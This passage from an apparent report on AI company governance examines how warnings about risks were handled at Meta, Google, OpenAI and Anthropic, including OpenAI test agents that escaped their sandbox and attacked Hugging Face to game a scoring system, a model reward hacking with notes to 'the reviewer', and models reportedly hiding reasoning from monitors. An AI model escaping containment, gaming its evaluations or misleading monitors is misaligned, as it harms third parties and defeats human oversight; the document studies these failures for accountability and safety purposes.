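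Even if the examples were mistakes, several departments had approved them. The approvers may have read the examples and accepted them, or they may have signed a very long document without reading all of it. In the second case, Meta would have accepted a risk that its senior staff never noticed, and NASA's definition of risk acceptance covers that too.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta staff in several departments were worried about the chatbots' sexual role-play, including with minors, and that some had objected. Reuters reported, citing two people, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers for being too cautious with AI companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Zuckerberg therefore seems to have wanted looser limits regardless of the standards.

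Still, of the four cases, this one is the clearest evidence that wording affects escalation. A contractor who came across a romantic conversation with a child and checked the standards would have found that it was acceptable under them, and so would have had no reason to report it. A list of permitted answers was enough to have this effect, without any praise for innovation or speed.

### Two emails and a release date at OpenAI

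In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to messages seen by The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company.

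The executives reportedly answered the employees' safety question about the monitoring by citing the schedule, without saying the employees were wrong. This is unusually direct evidence that a deadline affected the decision.

The emails were part of a longer series of complaints. A Chinese account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about possible flaws in the software OpenAI used for everyday security. The two employees said the company ignored these concerns or acted too slowly. Staff also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

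OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but he acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster. The two employees did have a channel, since their emails reached executives who could have slowed the tests.

Outside researchers had similar trouble. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle and colleagues at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy research non-profit, used OpenAI's official programme to report a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Wardle said the report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

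### The signs OpenAI saw before the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it kept the agents in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data.

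OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, describes several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared system as an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a message board of this kind. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
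- On 5 July, after the shared system had crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents began finding new ways out the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen such activity in May, and the staff on call had found a message board in June. This information did not reach the people who decided to resume testing. OpenAI's account gives no reason for the advice on 27 June, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call were thinking about a release date, misjudged the danger, or had no rule for when to stop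 a test.

OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

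This supports what the two employees had said, but better monitoring might not have been enough. The monitoring worked on 27 June, but staff decided to let the test continue. More alerts would have gone to the same staff, who would have judged them by the same standard. A rule that any agent found outside its permitted limits must be reported to a named executive might have helped more.

The link between the release date and the attack is also weaker than the emails suggest. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI did later release the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers. Hurrying to test models for release could still have left the whole testing environment poorly monitored, including for prototypes. But it is unclear from the published accounts which models the emails were about, and granting the employees'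 request might not have prevented this attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". In its technical report, the company accepted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It has since restricted its agents' access to the internet, expanded its monitoring and delayed some training.

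### What the investigators and California could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

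The researchers examined the agents much more closely than they examined OpenAI. Their scope excluded the company's own investigation, its plans for repairs, and the earlier incidents in training. They could not check OpenAI's technical report because they did not see it before it came out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, although they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, which harsh treatment might do, had affected some of their drafting choices. Their work is therefore strong evidence about why 700 agents attacked, but it does not explain why people at OpenAI kept the tests going.

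California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports his allegations that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly.

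Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The signs in May and June support this for the general danger, since agents had already reached the internet without permission. The particular route was harder to foresee, because the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw after OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about on 5 July.

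California has struggled to get OpenAI's internal records. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The 737 MAX investigators had far more material. If California's case goes ahead, it may be able to obtain the two employees' emails and the records of what happened on 27 June.

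### Competition as an explanation

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

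These are employees' impressions of what executives were thinking, and many of the concerns were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about agents escaping. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. If so, OpenAI probably had engineers who could have done some of this work earlier but had assigned them to other work.

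Victor Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight without anyone abolishing it. Reviewers keep their committees and procedures, but they have less time and lose the power to delay a product, so escalating a concern achieves less. Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image. The Bard case fits Frimpong's description of suppression, because Google had a genuine review team and procedure but did not follow the team's recommendation.

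The study cannot establish that competition is the cause. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had public controversies over AI governance, so comparing them can't show whether such controversies are more common under strong competition. To test that, Frimpong would have needed to include companies with little competition, or compare the same company before and after a rival's launch. The study also counts Microsoft as part of the pattern, despite finding less visible evidence of conflict there.

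Frimpong's evidence on Google fits the argument poorly. It relies heavily on the dismissals of two ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Both dismissals came before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots, so that race could not have caused them.

Frimpong's claim about escalation has even less support. One researcher did all the coding, using public sources and no interviews or internal records. The paper does not trace any concern from the employee who raised it to the executive who made the decision, and Frimpong acknowledges that such sources do not reveal confidential discussions. Google's different treatment of Meena and Bard is better evidence that competition matters, because the company and its principles stayed the same while its main rival moved ahead.

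### Whether deadlines are enough to explain the decisions

No public account of these episodes shows an executive citing an innovation mandate. The only rule anyone is known to have cited for going ahead is the one Gennai described, which barred reviewers from recommending for or against an experiment. In its account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mentions neither the two emails nor its *Preparedness Framework*. Staff may not have thought the framework applied, because it sets a high bar for severe harm.

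The lack of citations is weak evidence that wording had no influence, because people rarely quote a company's principles in an email and reporters have seen only a few of the messages. An AI leader at the Department of Veterans Affairs cited official guidance to explain a decision, but only when inspectors asked. No outsider is known to have questioned executives at Google or OpenAI in the same way.

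In these cases, Google's reviewers wrote down their recommendation, ChatGPT's testers mentioned their unease, and OpenAI's two employees emailed the executives. Each time, someone with more authority removed the warning, decided that other considerations outweighed it, or set it aside, so employee silence was not the main obstacle. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired all three of them, says that staff could raise safety concerns openly until the firings. However, employees who say nothing leave no emails for newspapers to find, so publicly documented cases will always make silence look rarer than it is.

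Deadlines explain some of these decisions better than others. OpenAI's executives gave the release date as their reason in 2026, and Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT in 2023. But a company with plenty of time could also have made the mistakes behind OpenAI's flattering update and Meta's standards. OpenAI said it released the update because user tests were favourable, and Meta had no launch date that would explain why its standards allowed romantic conversations with children.

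Wording plausibly played a role in two of the cases. Google's "experiment" label limited what reviewers could recommend, and Meta's list of acceptable answers left its staff with less to report. Neither text had to mention innovation to have this effect, but a desire to move quickly may have influenced both. For example, it would give an executive a good reason to call a chatbot an experiment.

The OpenAI emails are the strongest evidence that a deadline can lead a company to go ahead despite a warning, without the influence of pro-innovation language. The executives cited only the release date in their reply to the two employees, and someone who had never read the company's governance principles could have written the same reply.

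## Warnings after which AI companies slowed down

Anthropic and OpenAI have also added protections or postponed work after warnings, under the same documents that let them consider benefits or rivals. Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies' own announcements. Companies have good reason to publicise delays that make them look careful and to keep quiet about warnings they dismissed, so the public record probably makes caution look more common than it is.

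### Protections for Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic knew it needed them

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which gave the model stronger protections than any earlier Anthropic model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an online critique, describes a *Time* article reporting that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the protections.

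Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below one. Anyone who wanted to release Opus 4 with ordinary protections therefore had to show that it was well short of the threshold, and nobody had done so. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, so weak evidence counted in favour of going ahead. Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's extra protections if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

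Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the protections when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. They included software that screened conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the model's very large file. Because the protections were ready, they took less work to adopt, so a smaller risk was enough to justify using them.

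Anthropic did not report postponing Opus 4, so this decision was easier than a delay would have been. The new screening still used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for two main reasons. The first was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

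The second reason was the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule this out. The next day it announced that it would pause any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Preparedness Framework* required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

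OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It announced on 1 September that it was still holding back some small experimental runs. In the same announcement, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The interruption was brief, but OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

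OpenAI did not say who made these decisions, who recommended them or whether anyone objected. Under the framework, Sam Altman has the final say unless he delegates it. He wrote on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that its models' capabilities were outpacing safety (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Whether capabilities are outpacing safety is a matter of judgement, so his statement fits the two-week pause better than the restrictions on Astra, which followed from a written threshold.

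OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof to staff who want to continue a test after a serious security alert. The safety, security and research teams now receive an urgent alert when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this system had been in place in June and had treated the agents' message board as a likely breach, the staff on call would have needed proof that the alert was false to continue the test.

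### Anthropic's pauses that year

According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for unreleased models. It gave no exact dates, but the pause had probably begun by 14 August. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one referred to a complete halt.

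OpenAI's attack had led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests as well.

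Anthropic had also interrupted work in February, without a public incident. It discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than its systems could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated these only after fixing them. Safety may not have been the only motive for either decision, since a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product.

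### A low risk rating that outside reviewers only partly supported

Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, which covered models up to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

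If a low risk rating depends mainly on limited capabilities, it becomes less reliable with every stronger model. The risk would grow even if Anthropic kept all its safeguards as they were in July. After reading the internal version of the report, the reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems that the public report had already disclosed, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

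The review appeared more than two months after the report, too late to affect Anthropic's decisions in August. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it removed nothing.

In a May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) had already written that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic did not cite this criticism as a reason for any of the year's pauses when it later gave an account of them.

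### The research threshold and the six-week delay

Automated research is the use of AI to develop better AI, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. METR published two documents about it on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

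Five days later, Anthropic announced in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement. But METR had relied heavily on Anthropic's internal data, so both could have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. Meeting the threshold did not automatically require a delay, because under Anthropic's policy that duty also depends on what its competitors are doing.

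On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller-scale research would continue.

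Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Research that continues in the meantime presumably makes up for much of the lost time.

The estimate is a good reason not to assume that delaying a training run delays the danger by the same amount, but it does not measure what the company does with the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to close a serious security hole, the next model could be much safer even if it arrives almost as early as it would have without the delay. Similarly, delaying the pharmacy launch by three weeks protects children only if someone corrects the weight conversion.

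### What prompted each decision

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Possible crossing of a weapons threshold | Nothing; the company added protections | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Signs of cheating in training | One training run, which restarted from an earlier point | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Too many unchecked RL environments | Changes to RL environments | About a month |
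| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Hugging Face attack | RL on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Possible crossing of the Critical cyber threshold | Astra work that missed new security requirements | Until the work met them |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk RL | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Security and alignment concerns; no incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

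A threshold seems to help a warning reach decision-makers quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within days of testing it. By contrast, almost eight weeks passed between May, when a team first saw agents using an improvised message board, and July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the Astra decision in August, when everyone there was presumably more alert, so the attack may explain much of the decision's speed.

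The Opus 4 decision is better evidence that thresholds affect what companies do, because Anthropic acted on one when there had been no recent public disaster. OpenAI also described stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology. Neither company reported stopping work in these cases. The public record is consistent with the idea that thresholds can lead companies to add safeguards, while incidents make executives more willing to interrupt training.

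An incident can also make a pause less damaging to the company. Customers and investors expect a response, and a rival with similar problems is less likely to race ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. So although competition for customers usually discourages delay, competition for investors and staff can encourage it.

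Outside scrutiny had some influence. The UK institute's report was one of the incidents Anthropic responded to in August, and METR published its criticisms shortly before the November delay. But evaluators depend on companies for access. Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no early access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

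General policy wording explains these decisions poorly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards, yet it interrupted or postponed work in April, the summer and November. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Amodei defended the looser policy as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had been commercially costly, including delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that they were costly but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

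Flexible rules also make it hard for outsiders to predict when a company will stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

More specific wording probably did matter. Both companies treated a model as dangerous when they could not rule out that it was, so an evaluator's doubts affected what the company did. Anthropic's written policy required this for Opus 4. A general call for speed does not remove such a requirement, but it could affect how hard staff try to rule out the danger.

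### Risks that have no clear threshold

OpenAI could measure Astra's hacking ability fairly directly. The model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Misalignment is much harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to tell whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests.

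OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training but has not published a standard for how much is enough. Part of its evidence for Astra came from a trap based on the Hugging Face attack. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model that avoids one familiar kind of attack might still attempt another.

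Without a clear threshold, the response to an alert depends more on the person who reads it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty RL environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing such warnings.

Those warnings could have been important. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic also admitted that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents it reported in July took place in those outside evaluations.

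None of the decisions in the table was about an ordinary product fault. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features in the spring, but they did it to free people for security work. The pharmacy assistant's wrong doses would not cross any of these thresholds or interest an evaluator of catastrophic risks, and they might not cause a public incident until a child had been harmed.

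## Accounts from whistleblowers and former employees

Former employees can describe warnings that their companies never made public. In some accounts, the risk never reached a reviewer. In others, someone recorded the risk but postponed dealing with it, or leaders knew about it and went ahead. A few people say their employer punished them for speaking up.

### Risks that never reached a reviewer

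Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024. That June he told the New York Times about a test Microsoft had run in India in 2022, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing. The two companies' joint safety board had to approve such tests, but Kokotajlo said he had learned that Microsoft went ahead without seeking its approval. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it.

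Kokotajlo had heard the story secondhand and produced no documents, so readers that June had some reason to believe Microsoft's denial. He turned out to be right, which is a reason not to treat company denials as conclusive. In his departing message to colleagues, he blamed a rush to move forward, which he thought people were rationalising.

A risk can also go unrecorded because a record of it would be dangerous to the company. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate committee about an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors had the recording deleted. He and other researchers gave Congress a large set of internal documents. Meta said the researchers had picked documents to fit a false story, and that privacy law could require it to delete data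 about young children. The case concerns virtual reality rather than an AI model, and the researchers blamed the company's lawyers rather than calls to move faster.

### Risks that companies recorded and put off

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In December 2023 he found that it would produce violent and sexualised images, and reported this internally. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, saying he had spent months asking the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to give the app a higher age rating.

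Jones had direct evidence of the fault because he had made the pictures himself, but his explanation for the delay was second-hand. He told CNBC he had heard in meetings that the product team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had only enough people to deal with the worst. Microsoft replied that it had proper channels for such concerns, and had earlier said that his techniques did not get past its filters. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used. Blocking a few words takes much less work than retraining a model, so the quick response does not show that Microsoft could have solved the whole problem in December.

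The role of deadlines is clearer in accounts from OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the safety tests of GPT-4o, that OpenAI had squeezed them into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 also received an answer about the schedule.

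David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thinks the problem is OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, because the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

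Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means looking for problems in products and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his view that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. If a company's method is to release first and repair later, deferring repairs is part of the plan. A reviewer at the pharmacy company could put off fixing the wrong doses and see the delay as normal company practice. Robinson comes closer than any other former employee to blaming a phrase, although he was objecting to the practice it describes.

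He also gave the example of a training run in which OpenAI's safeguards failed again, even though the company had tightened them after the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring system raised an alert but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that paraphrases the essay at length and in a sensational tone. OpenAI's alert rule now gives staff 30 minutes to prove that such an alert is false.

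Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. But the Columbia investigators credited the Navy's reactor record largely to who held authority over waivers. Hiring people from the nuclear industry would not reproduce that arrangement if the executives responsible for launches kept the final say.

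### Risks that leaders knew about

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he blamed the leaders' priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike, who would have known directly as co-leader, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he had a personal interest in how the two companies compared, though he had criticised OpenAI before he announced the move.

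OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. It dissolved Superalignment that same month and the AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. A company can have good reasons for each change, but each time an employee with a concern has to find out again who handles it.

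Also in February 2026, a researcher left OpenAI after two years because of "deep reservations" about its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to the radio station KFGO. She feared the company could use the advertising to manipulate users. She criticized OpenAI for deciding to go ahead, not for overlooking the danger.

The best-known resignation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in a partisan newsletter article, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). His post drew more than 100 million views within days. He had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026), but *Former Anthropic, OpenAI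 employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (ABC News, 2026) described him as a safety researcher. The difference matters because someone who builds models can see how fast the work is going but may never see how a reviewer handles a risk report.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Coxon blamed the race between companies and that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision. His post did not identify a particular warning that Anthropic had dropped. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

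Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So nobody seriously disputes that senior people at Anthropic know about the danger. People disagree about whether they should go ahead anyway, and the company's main answer is its argument about less careful rivals.

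Employees who stayed had already made a similar point in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, over a third of the total. The appeal to government suggests that the signatories saw competition as a problem no single company could solve. Signing the letter shows concern about the industry's pace, but it is not evidence that managers ignored reports from the signatories.

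*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to these sources, the models are hard to contain in tests, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

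Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. The models were still unreleased, so the companies had not yet overruled anyone on their release. But keeping a model inside the company also means accepting some risk, and the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills and added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

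### The employees OpenAI fired in October 2026

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its study of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

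Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this.
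- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about the design of the Astra model. They had heard a rumour about a leaked memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

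OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

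OpenAI has not published what information they mishandled. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, thought the company should have disclosed more. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information is crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified. METR declined to comment to NPR.

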